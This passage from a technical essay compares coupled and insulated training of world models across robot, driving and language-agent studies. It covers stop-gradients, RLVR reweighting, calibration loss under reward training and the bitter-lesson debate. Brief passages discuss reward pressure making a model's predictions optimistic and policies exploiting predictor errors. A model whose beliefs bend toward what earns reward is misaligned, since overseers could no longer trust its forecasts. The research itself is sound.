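Coupling helped in every comparison, and the best version of each model had no tokens. For MolmoAct2, adding tokens to the coupled version reduced its score by 12.2 points, so the tokens may have competed with the expert's gradient.

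In the insulated versions without tokens, the backbone learned nothing from the robot recordings, because the stop-gradient blocked the only loss computed on those recordings. It learned only from general images and text, much like the frozen backbones that failed in the earlier study. An insulated world model, by contrast, would learn to predict what happens in the recordings. The low scores therefore show the effect of withholding robot experience from the backbone, which insulation from reward does not require.

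The MolmoAct2 results also suggest that the training schedule matters for robot arms. The released MolmoAct2, whose backbone learned from action tokens before its expert was added, scored 32.9% after a short adaptation to the test environments. The insulated version that used tokens but trained the backbone and expert together scored 22.0%. But the two models also differed in their training data, and the released model's adaptation let the action gradient reach the backbone.

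Hancock and colleagues had only enough compute to train once per condition. Each run for the driving models took about 15,000 GPU-hours. A different random seed could change the smaller differences, including the safety results. The large difference without tokens is more credible because coupling also helped under the other schedules and in both robot models. All tests in which the models acted were in simulation.

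### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies agree that a stop-gradient is harmful when the backbone has no other way to learn about actions. Driess and colleagues stated this as a condition of their method, and Hancock and colleagues supplied the evidence. They differ on how widely to use the stop-gradient, which Driess and colleagues recommend and Hancock and colleagues question as a default.

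The two studies also measured different things. Driess and colleagues focused on whether a robot follows instructions, often in rooms it has never seen. Hancock and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each robot environment, so a robot that ignored its instruction and did the obvious task could still score well. Their test could therefore miss the main harm knowledge insulation is meant to prevent.

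The driving models' written rationales were scored by automated comparison with reference answers. On ordinary scenes, when both parts trained together with tokens, 64.9% of the coupled model's rationales passed, against 64.7% of the insulated model's. Without tokens, the coupled model did better, at 63.5% against 56.6%. Insulation did not consistently preserve the ability to write good rationales, perhaps because every version kept training on image-and-text data. This fits the earlier finding that such data can protect a model's use of language even without a stop-gradient.

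It is less clear whether coupling is harmful because a new expert starts with random weights. Driess and colleagues report one result that supports this explanation, in which a model that generated actions mostly with the backbone's existing weights followed instructions better than π0. If random weights were the main problem in driving, training the expert first should have made coupling work better, but the coupled model with tokens scored 0.625 with the expert trained first and 0.703 when both parts trained together. However, the expert-first schedule gave the backbone 100,000 fewer updates, which may have lowered the score.

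### Models that predict the scene

Two studies from November 2026 are more relevant to world models because the part they insulate predicts how a scene will change.

*SplatWAM* (Lu, Senthilkumar and colleagues, 2026) represents a scene as 2,048 soft coloured 3D blobs. The model predicts how the blobs will move when a robot acts, and a renderer can turn the predicted blobs into an image from any angle. The researchers trained the model on prediction alone for 40,000 steps, then attached a policy that learned to imitate recorded actions and trained both for another 60,000 steps. As in Dreamer 4, the prediction tokens cannot attend to the policy's tokens or the goal.

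They compared three versions of the second stage on simulated tasks with a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons. The first used only the main losses for prediction and imitation. The second added a rendering loss, which compares an image of the predicted scene with an image of the real one. The third kept the rendering loss but blocked the policy's gradient. They measured image fidelity in decibels (dB), where an increase of 3 dB roughly halves the squared error.

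| Second stage of training | Image fidelity | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on, no rendering loss | 22.00 dB | 52.0% |
| Policy gradient on, rendering loss | 22.61 dB | 54.5% |
| Policy gradient blocked, rendering loss | 24.36 dB | 46.7% |

Fidelity was 24.02 dB before the second stage, so coupling made the model's predictions worse, and the rendering loss recovered only part of the difference. In the last two rows, which give the like-for-like comparison, coupling increased the squared error by about 50% but raised task success by 7.8 points. Each success rate is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points for the version in the first row, so the gain in task success is unlikely to be only noise. Lu and colleagues describe blocking as slowing policy learning, so the gain might shrink with longer training.

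The policy performed better despite the poorer predictions because it never used them. It chose actions from the model's features of past and present scenes. An agent that planned by comparing predicted futures would depend more on their accuracy and might lose some of the benefit of coupling. The drop in fidelity may simply mean that the two tasks competed for the same weights. It is not evidence of optimism, since imitation does not favour predictions in which the robot succeeds.

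Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026), in *ZERITH V2.5*, used a much larger predictive model, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. A policy reads the features that the generator computes for the current image and for several future moments, without waiting for it to produce finished video. To control how much of the policy's gradient reaches the generator, Han and colleagues replace each feature x with

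sg(x) + β·(x − sg(x))

This always equals x, but it multiplies the backward gradient by β. The standard training keeps β at 0 for the first 5% of joint training, raises it gradually to 1 by the 10% mark, and leaves it there. The control experiment kept β at 0 throughout.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as lighting, camera position and object layout. Every model in the table below was trained on the same demonstrations for 30,000 updates in total.

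| Training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Action gradient blocked throughout | 90.90% | 32.48% |
| Action gradient phased in | 92.35% | 37.54% |
| 3,000 updates of video prediction first, then action gradient phased in | 95.35% | 56.70% |

In single training runs, permanent blocking reduced success by 1.45 percentage points on LIBERO and 5.06 on LIBERO-Plus. In a separate set of three runs, the standard configuration averaged 39.93% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.39 points above its single-run score. The 5-point loss is therefore plausible but not well measured.

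Training the generator on video of the target tasks before adding the policy had a much larger effect than the action gradient. In experiments with three runs per condition, this training raised LIBERO-Plus scores by 17.55 to 19.16 points, depending on how the model used information about the scene's geometry. The gain came from the generator, since putting the improved weights only in the policy and restoring the original generator reduced the score by 3.94 points. A developer who wants an insulated model may therefore gain more from better predictive training than from removing the stop-gradient.

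Han and colleagues did not test whether permanent blocking would still hurt after this extra video training, but they measured the gradients just before the policy began to learn. The video training had reduced the generator's prediction loss from 7.09 to 0.21, yet the action gradient reaching the generator was still 96% as large as before. This could mean that the policy needed changes to the generator that video training had not made. The gradient may also have been large because the policy was still untrained, since even an ideal generator would receive large gradients from a policy that makes large errors.

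### Substitute training signals

Action tokens are the most direct substitute for the action expert's gradient because they encode the same movements. They work best when the backbone trains on them before the expert is added. With that schedule, adding a stop-gradient did not reduce the NVIDIA driving model's route progress and coincided with fewer at-fault collisions.

Whether action tokens are acceptable depends on the reason for insulation. Training on them lets the choice of actions shape the backbone, but it adds no pressure towards higher reward, because the backbone is trained only to predict what the demonstrator did. Its predictions can still become optimistic if developers keep only recordings of successful attempts, as in the lava example.

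Predicting the scene is a stricter substitute, since it does not require the model to choose or copy actions. But the model learns much more from some prediction tasks than from others. A video generator learns by removing noise from future frames. During the extra video training in ZERITH V2.5, Han and colleagues varied the noise from none to enough to hide the future frame completely. The LIBERO-Plus score was 56.70% with varied noise and 35.90% with only the maximum noise, which matches how the policy later uses the generator. These scores again come from single runs.

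Han and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that, when the future is completely hidden, the best prediction is the average of all possible futures. A planner that receives only a pedestrian's average position has the same problem. When the future is partly visible, the model has to distinguish between the possibilities. They have not directly tested whether this caused the difference.

The prediction task also has to improve the features that the policy uses. *World Tokens* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model in which 256 tokens supply both a policy and a video predictor. Both losses change the tokens, so the model is coupled, and the study did not test a stop-gradient. On LIBERO's long tasks, the full model succeeded 97.0% of the time, and removing video prediction reduced this to 95.0%.

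The full model's video predictor received only an outline of the starting image, so it had to get most other details of the scene from the shared tokens. When Tang and colleagues gave it the full-colour image instead, success fell to 91.5%, lower than with no video prediction. The predictor could then copy much of the scene's appearance from the image, so it relied less on useful information in the tokens. Success also fell, to 94.1%, when the policy could bypass the tokens and read the backbone directly. A prediction loss is therefore a poor substitute for the action gradient if the model can reduce the loss without learning what the policy needs, or if the policy relies on other features.

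An agent that learns from reward may have no demonstrator's actions to predict. Its closest equivalent to action tokens is the reward-prediction gradient used in the Dreamer agents. Reward prediction could replace some of the information lost by blocking a return-maximising gradient, but the robot and driving experiments do not test how much.

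## Language models trained on reward through all their weights

In robot models, a stop-gradient can separate the backbone from the action expert. A large language model has no such boundary, because a single network with a single output both predicts and acts. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a large body of text, without any reward. This produces a kind of world model. To predict what a computer prints after a command, for example, the network has to capture how computers behave. In reinforcement learning, the same output determines what the model writes, and developers adjust the same weights so that this text earns more reward.

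A return-maximising gradient couples these language models' world models to reward, on a larger scale than in the game, robot and driving agents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's finished answer with a known solution, or runs tests on its code, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The reward depends on the actual result, so the model gains nothing by overestimating its chance of success.

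### Reweighting the original model

Developers often penalise the new model, π, for moving away from the original one, π₀. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The best possible π is

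π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.5. Correct answers gain a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the trained model is correct with probability

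0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.65

The penalty stops training from raising the model's accuracy above 65%. A model that is correct 65% of the time scores 0.41. A model that was always correct would score 1 − 0.5 ln 5, or about 0.195, slightly less than the untouched model's 0.20.

A developer could instead leave the original model unchanged, sample five answers and use a perfect checker to pick a correct one. This succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Insulation is therefore possible here without losing accuracy, but each use requires five answers instead of the trained model's one. The number of samples needed rises steeply when correct answers are rare. If the original model is right once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model is right 96% of the time, and matching it takes about 3,100 samples from the original.

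Sampling also works only where someone can check the answers. A program can test code before anyone uses it, but nobody can send five versions of an email and keep the one that gets the best reply. Without a checker, a developer might take the most common answer, which fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### What reward adds to repeated sampling

The formula only reweights answers that the original model could already give. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for real models. Before and after reward training, the study measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, code and questions about images.

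The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) steadily fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the original model had solved.

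The original model's pass@256 exceeded the trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 points for all six training algorithms tested. A developer with an insulated model and a perfect checker could therefore have solved far more problems than the coupled model did in one attempt, but would have had to generate up to 256 answers per problem.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains the decline at high k with a theorem about solution strategies. Suppose that 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the rest only with geometry, and that a model tries each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training shifts the model to algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@10 falls to about 90% because the model now rarely tries geometry. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes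 some problem harder to solve. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem. A model that learns to recognise geometry problems can avoid the trade-off, and Liu shows that in an idealised form of training, the loss disappears if each problem has its own policy.

Training can also remove useful answers by chance. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses should fall mainly on problems that the original model solves only occasionally, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a right one. If each sample has a 2% chance of being right, about 85% of eight-sample batches will contain no right answer to reinforce.

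Several replies dispute the conclusion that reward adds no new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems, which hid the gain in the overall score. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests. However, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of these gains may still come from reweighting solutions the original model could already produce.

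The distinction matters less for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds about once in 13. Training on short, solvable problems can therefore make long solutions achievable, even if every individual step was already likely. The original model could in theory have produced the same solution, but no developer would pay for 70,000 samples. To compete, an insulated model would need a checker for the individual steps.

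*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward training mainly improves selection where the original model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let the trained models overtake the originals at high k. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Because distillation uses an imitation gradient, a developer can use it to add abilities to a language model without training that model directly on reward, although the stronger model has usually been trained on reward.

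### Small add-on weights

Reward training does not have to change all the weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with B of size 4,096 × 1 and A of size 1 × 4,096 adds only 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adapters this small matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Schulman's explanation is that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most about one bit of information per attempt, so there is little to store. In text prediction, every token supplies a target, and adapters fall behind full training when the dataset is large.

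An adapter leaves the original predictor intact, so a developer can recover it by switching the adapter off. The acting model is still coupled, because it computes with both W and BA, and its internal predictions may have changed. But one copy of the large network can serve as both an insulated forecaster and a reward-trained agent, with little extra memory. The WM-PPO agent described below works this way.

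### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained GPT-4 to 0.074 after further training. That training included imitation of written examples as well as reinforcement learning from human preferences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward.

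The reweighting formula predicts a loss of calibration even when every reward is accurate. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and B for 30%. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/0.5) and raises its probability to 84%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99%. This is the right way to act, since always choosing A earns the most reward. But the probability is no longer a good forecast, because training has turned the output from a statement of probability into a choice, not because the model has become optimistic about the world.

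A reward can also train a model to report its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. They found that ordinary reward training made calibration worse, while their version improved it without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question that the model had not trained on. The repair depends on a checker during training, but not afterwards.

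Language models may retain the information needed for calibrated confidence after ordinary reward training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. Reward training improved behaviour by changing the final distribution over outputs and left those representations largely unchanged. This suggests that a poorly calibrated model can still contain a usable signal that it has made a mistake. The finding covers arithmetic, where the reward is exact, and may not extend to rewards based on human approval, which a model can earn by sounding sure.

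### Keeping a prediction loss during reward training

Language models increasingly work as agents that take an action, such as running a search or a command, and read the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model on its actions but does not use the results as prediction targets. Three methods from 2026 do, and they differ in which gradients reach the predictor.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, introduced PaW in June. It minimises

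reinforcement learning loss + λ · prediction loss

where both losses change the same weights, so the predictor is fully coupled. The model cannot see the result of an action when it chooses that action, and it generates no predictions once training is over. The weight λ is 1 minus the agent's average return as a share of the maximum. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, λ is 0.3, so prediction matters less as the agent improves.

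The tests included ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Adding the prediction loss to two standard algorithms raised success by 1.0 to 7.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 2.9 to 9.1 on WebShop, with about 2% more training time. Gains on questions that required web-style searches were 0.9 to 3.0 points. The effect was largest for a small Llama model that had almost never earned a reward on WebShop. Its success rate rose from 4.0% to 62.2%, because the prediction loss gave it something to learn from until it began to succeed. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the actions, most of the benefit disappeared.

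PaW needed an unusual prediction loss. With the standard log loss, it did worse than reward alone on ALFWorld (68.5% against 70.0%), apparently because it trained the model to predict unpredictable details such as product codes. Lu and colleagues replaced −ln p with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and ignored tokens once p exceeded 0.2. This largely disregards tokens to which the model gives very low probability. But unlike log loss, it does not reward accurate probabilities. For an event with a 60% chance, the average of 1 − p is lowest when the model gives the event a probability of 1, and the cut-off removes any pressure to raise p above 0.2. PaW therefore improves the agent without training a reliable forecaster.

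*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (February 2026) describes RWML, which also trains the predictor with reinforcement learning. The model reads a recorded action, reasons about it, and predicts the result. It receives a reward of 1 if a separate text-comparison model rates the prediction as close enough to the actual result, and 0 otherwise. The gradient maximises return, but the return measures prediction accuracy. Because the actions and results are already recorded, the model can't increase its reward by making the world easier to predict.

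After this stage, the model's ALFWorld success rate had risen from 13.0% to 32.6%, even though it had received no reward for completing tasks. A control model rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1%. The researchers then trained the same weights on task success, which raised the success rate to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for a model trained on task reward alone. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service with software tools, the two-stage model scored 43.7% and the model trained on task reward alone scored 38.0%. Task reward therefore changes the predictor only in the second stage, when there is no prediction loss to preserve its accuracy.

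Training the model to reproduce the same recorded results word for word worked much worse than RWML. It lowered ALFWorld success to 2.8% and the score on a general knowledge test from 77.3% to 67.2%, while RWML lowered the test score to 74.9%. It also changed a larger share of the weights. A prediction loss can therefore damage a pretrained model's skills and knowledge even without reward.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, insulated the predictor throughout. Their November method, WM-PPO, attaches three separate adapters to one frozen language model: a policy, a critic that estimates the chance of success, and a world model. Only errors in predicting the next observation change the world model's adapter. At each step:

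1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts what each action would lead to.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted result.
4. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the action with the best estimate, and uses the average estimate as an extra target for the critic.

The agent also replays some episodes with a different action to check whether the critic's preferences agree with real outcomes. Comparisons that have not proved reliable get little or no weight, which limits how far the policy can exploit the predictor's errors.

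| Method | What trains the predictor | Gain on ALFWorld | Gain on a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaW | Prediction loss and task reward together | 1.0 to 7.9 points | 2.9 to 9.1 points (WebShop) |
| RWML | Reward for accurate prediction, then task reward | 6.9 points | 5.7 points (τ²-Bench) |
| WM-PPO | Prediction loss only | 24.0 points | 13.6 points (ScienceWorld) |

The gains are not directly comparable, because each study used its own models and baseline. WM-PPO's baseline was PPO, which scored 63.5% on ALFWorld and 39.3% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. Gao and colleagues also ran PaW in their setup. It scored 85.4% on ALFWorld, close to WM-PPO's 87.5%, but only 35.6% on ScienceWorld, against WM-PPO's 52.9%. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a coupled predictor (PaW) and an insulated one (WM-PPO) in language agents, and the insulated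 one scored higher on both benchmarks. But PaW was run only once, and the two methods use predictions so differently that the stop-gradient may have had little to do with the result.

Other controls suggest that much of WM-PPO's gain came from something other than the world model's predictions. Adding only the replayed episodes brought PPO to 78.5% on ALFWorld. A version without a world model, which learned to estimate each action's chance of success directly, reached 84.4% on ALFWorld and 46.1% on ScienceWorld. A matching version with the world model but without the extra critic target scored 88.4% and 47.2%. Prediction therefore added about 4 points over direct estimates on ALFWorld, which is well within the variation between runs, and about 1 point on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar amount of experience.

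In single runs, freezing the world model after its initial training reduced success to 76.3% and 38.7%. On ScienceWorld, its predictions became less accurate as the policy reached new situations. An insulated predictor has to keep learning from the agent's current experience, as the Dreamer agents' world models do, and reward still influences what the agent experiences.

WM-PPO uses its insulated world model only during training and deploys the policy alone. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, the agent used the world model while acting. A fixed policy proposed four actions at each step, and the agent took the one whose predicted result the critic scored highest. The agent succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four proposals. Training the policy on the same kind of comparison and then letting it act alone gave 65.3%. As with the five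 samples and the checker, selection at every use gave nearly the same accuracy as training. This method used predicted results and a critic instead of a perfect checker, so it also works where nobody can try out every action.

### Pretraining is still improving

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026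 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

These gains came without reward. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss curve, which falls over time too. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created, and Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

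OpenAI's figures also show that a developer would give up a lot by stopping after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Sampling from an insulated model and checking the results might recover some of this progress, but nobody has measured how much at that scale.

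Better prediction helps both kinds of system. If pretraining raised the original model's success rate in the first example from 20% to 40%, reward training with the same β would bring it to 83%. Four samples with a perfect checker would reach 87%, so matching the reward-trained model would take four samples per use instead of five.

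## What the bitter lesson implies for modular agents

Better pretraining helps both insulated and coupled agents, so it doesn't show which will do better as computing power grows. Richard Sutton's well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) seems to favour coupled agents. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use large amounts of computation eventually outperform other methods by a wide margin, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argues that adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system when the amount of computation is fixed, but that far more computation becomes available within a few years.

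He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with a value function learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed features such as SIFT, a formula for describing small patches of an image, for neural networks that learn their own features.

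In each case, building in knowledge helped at first and later held back progress. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, however much is already available. He also warns against building in "how we think we think". He considers the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, endlessly complex, so he wants developers to build in only the methods an agent can use to discover them.

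### The case against a fixed boundary

Sutton's essay doesn't discuss end-to-end training, but its argument against building in how we think our minds work is easy to extend. People think of themselves as having beliefs and desires, and an agent with an insulated world model has the same division, which a stop-gradient makes permanent. A large enough learner might find a better division, in which some knowledge serves every goal, some serves only one, and much of the network is used both to predict and to choose actions. The closest precedent is in computer vision, where neural networks that learned features from the task outperformed SIFT features, which were the same for every task.

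The argument can also be made formally. A developer who trains end to end can set the weight on the reward signal to zero and get the insulated agent, so the best agent trained end to end is at least as good as the best insulated one.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses similar reasoning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to compare tool AIs, which only supply information, with agent AIs, which act. An agent can always limit itself to supplying information, so with enough data it can match or exceed any tool. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools partly for economic reasons. For example, if a person who approves each trade accounts for half of a trading system's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed.

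Gwern also argues that learning to act makes a system better at learning to predict. For example, a researcher comparing several treatments will usually find the best one sooner by dropping the clearly worse ones early than by testing all of them equally. Similarly, a system that can act can choose its own data, decide how long to work on a problem, and adjust the design of its own network.

An agent with an insulated world model can get almost all of these benefits. It can act without human approval, choose experiments and decide how long to search, while its world model learns only from what the agent observes. Some of these choices let reward influence the data, but none requires training the world model with gradients that maximise return. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.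 That view fits an agent that learns its world model from prediction and its policy from reward.

The formal argument has a different weakness. It concerns the best possible agent, which training may not find. In the operations research example, the integrated method could represent the best decision rule but needed much more data to find it.

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, applied the bitter lesson to perception in *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes him as believing that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Researchers have traditionally divided vision into tasks such as tracking points, outlining objects and reconstructing scenes in 3D. Sitzmann expects that models which go directly from perception to action will absorb these tasks.

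Sitzmann objects to hand-made representations between seeing and acting, and wants to replace them with world models. Woods describes a system from his group in which a video model receives a picture of a desk and an instruction to pick up a mug, then generates a video of someone doing so. A separate step tracks the hand in the video and makes a robot copy its path. The video model needs no gradient from the robot's movements. Sitzmann considers this a first step, and how best to turn a world model's output into actions remains an open question. Fox's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a newer family of robot models that start from video generators and then learn to act. They can be coupled or insulated, depending on whether learning to act changes the video network.

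### What counts as human knowledge

Most of Sutton's examples involve knowledge of a particular domain, such as chess or speech. A stop-gradient contains no such knowledge, and the same line of code works for Atari games, cars and household robots. Predicting the next observation is also a general method that improves with computation, as OpenAI's pretraining losses illustrate. Unlike SIFT's hand-designed features, an insulated world model's features are learned and can improve with more data. The stop-gradient does build in its designers' view of how minds should work, which is that an agent should not believe something because it wants it to be true.

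Sutton's own design includes a similar division. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the agent's current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. He said the transition model is "not learned from reward". The agent builds it by acting and observing what happens. The model also has to include reward, which he called a small but crucial part of it.

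Oak, an architecture proposed by Richard Sutton, may not fully insulate its world model from reward. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* describes how features that help Oak plan become the basis for more abstract ones. Reward can therefore influence which concepts the agent uses, even if its forecasts are trained only for accuracy. Value-weighted prediction losses have a similar effect. Oak is not yet feasible because it needs networks that can keep learning without forgetting.

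Sutton also sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he said the two "should be friends" but researchers attached to existing knowledge have tended to dismiss learning. His former student Khurram Javed argued in the same interview that agents should plan with simulators they have learned. An agent can correct such a simulator from experience, while errors in a simulator built by engineers remain until the engineers notice them. A world model insulated from reward meets this requirement if it keeps learning.

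In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that human design ever disappears. He argues that convolutional networks, then the standard networks for images, worked well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the training procedure and label the data. Brooks calls ignoring this work sleight of hand, and wants comparisons to include the total cost of each approach. Coupled agents also need plenty of human design. In the driving experiments by Hancock and colleagues, for example, the benefit of coupling depended on the training schedule.

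Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of Sutton. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all you need. Neither reading gives much support to end-to-end training. The soft reading counts against insulation only if blocking the reward gradient counts as relying on human knowledge. If the hard reading is right, it should hardly matter whether that gradient reaches the world model.

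Sutton's essay overlooks the human knowledge in training data. A language model depends on what people have written, whereas a chess program can generate its own games. Sutton accepts that language models are a mixed case for the bitter lesson and thinks the finite supply of text may eventually limit them. But this limit comes from the source of the data, and an insulated agent that acts in the world can collect new data just as well as a coupled one.

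*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply to Sitzmann from a vision laboratory at Brown University, also disputes what counts as human knowledge. Sitzmann treats 3D as a hand-crafted representation. The reply argues that 3D shape is a physical quantity that people can measure, with a CT scanner for example, and that general learning methods can use the measurements. Learning from them may also take less data. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, trained on fewer than a million examples, while image generators train on billions of pictures. The comparison is only suggestive because these systems do different jobs.

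The reply's point about uses of computer vision outside robotics is more relevant to insulation. Engineers use it to measure things, and scientists use it to study animal behaviour. A network trained for one robot's actions might serve these users less well than one trained to predict what happens.

### When training in parts needs less data

Two of Sutton's four cases are games, in which a program can generate as much experience as training requires. When experience is hard to collect, the amount of data each method needs also matters.

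Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, studied this for self-driving cars, which must almost never fail. Both worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Testing directly whether a system's failure rate is as low as ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a smaller test would probably contain no failures either way. But suppose that the system fails only if several things go wrong together. The camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If each of T such events is at most c times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is in general, then

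P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

where p₁ to p_T are the events' separate probabilities. With three events, probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and c = 1.1, the failure rate is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Their formula implies that about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish this with 95% confidence. A direct test would need on the order of 10¹⁸.

The saving depends on the events being nearly independent. If the radar fails whenever the camera does, c is a million for the radar and the bound becomes a million times weaker. The saving also comes from testing the parts separately, which a developer could still do after end-to-end training if each part kept its original meaning. Much of the self-driving industry has since moved towards end-to-end training.

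Training only on the final result can also fail completely. In *Failures of Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a network k small pictures, each of a line that counted as +1 or −1 depending on its angle. The network had to report the product of the k numbers. One part scored each picture and another combined the scores. The network learned quickly when it also received the correct number for each picture during training, but with only the product it failed for k of 3 or more, even after eight times as many training steps.

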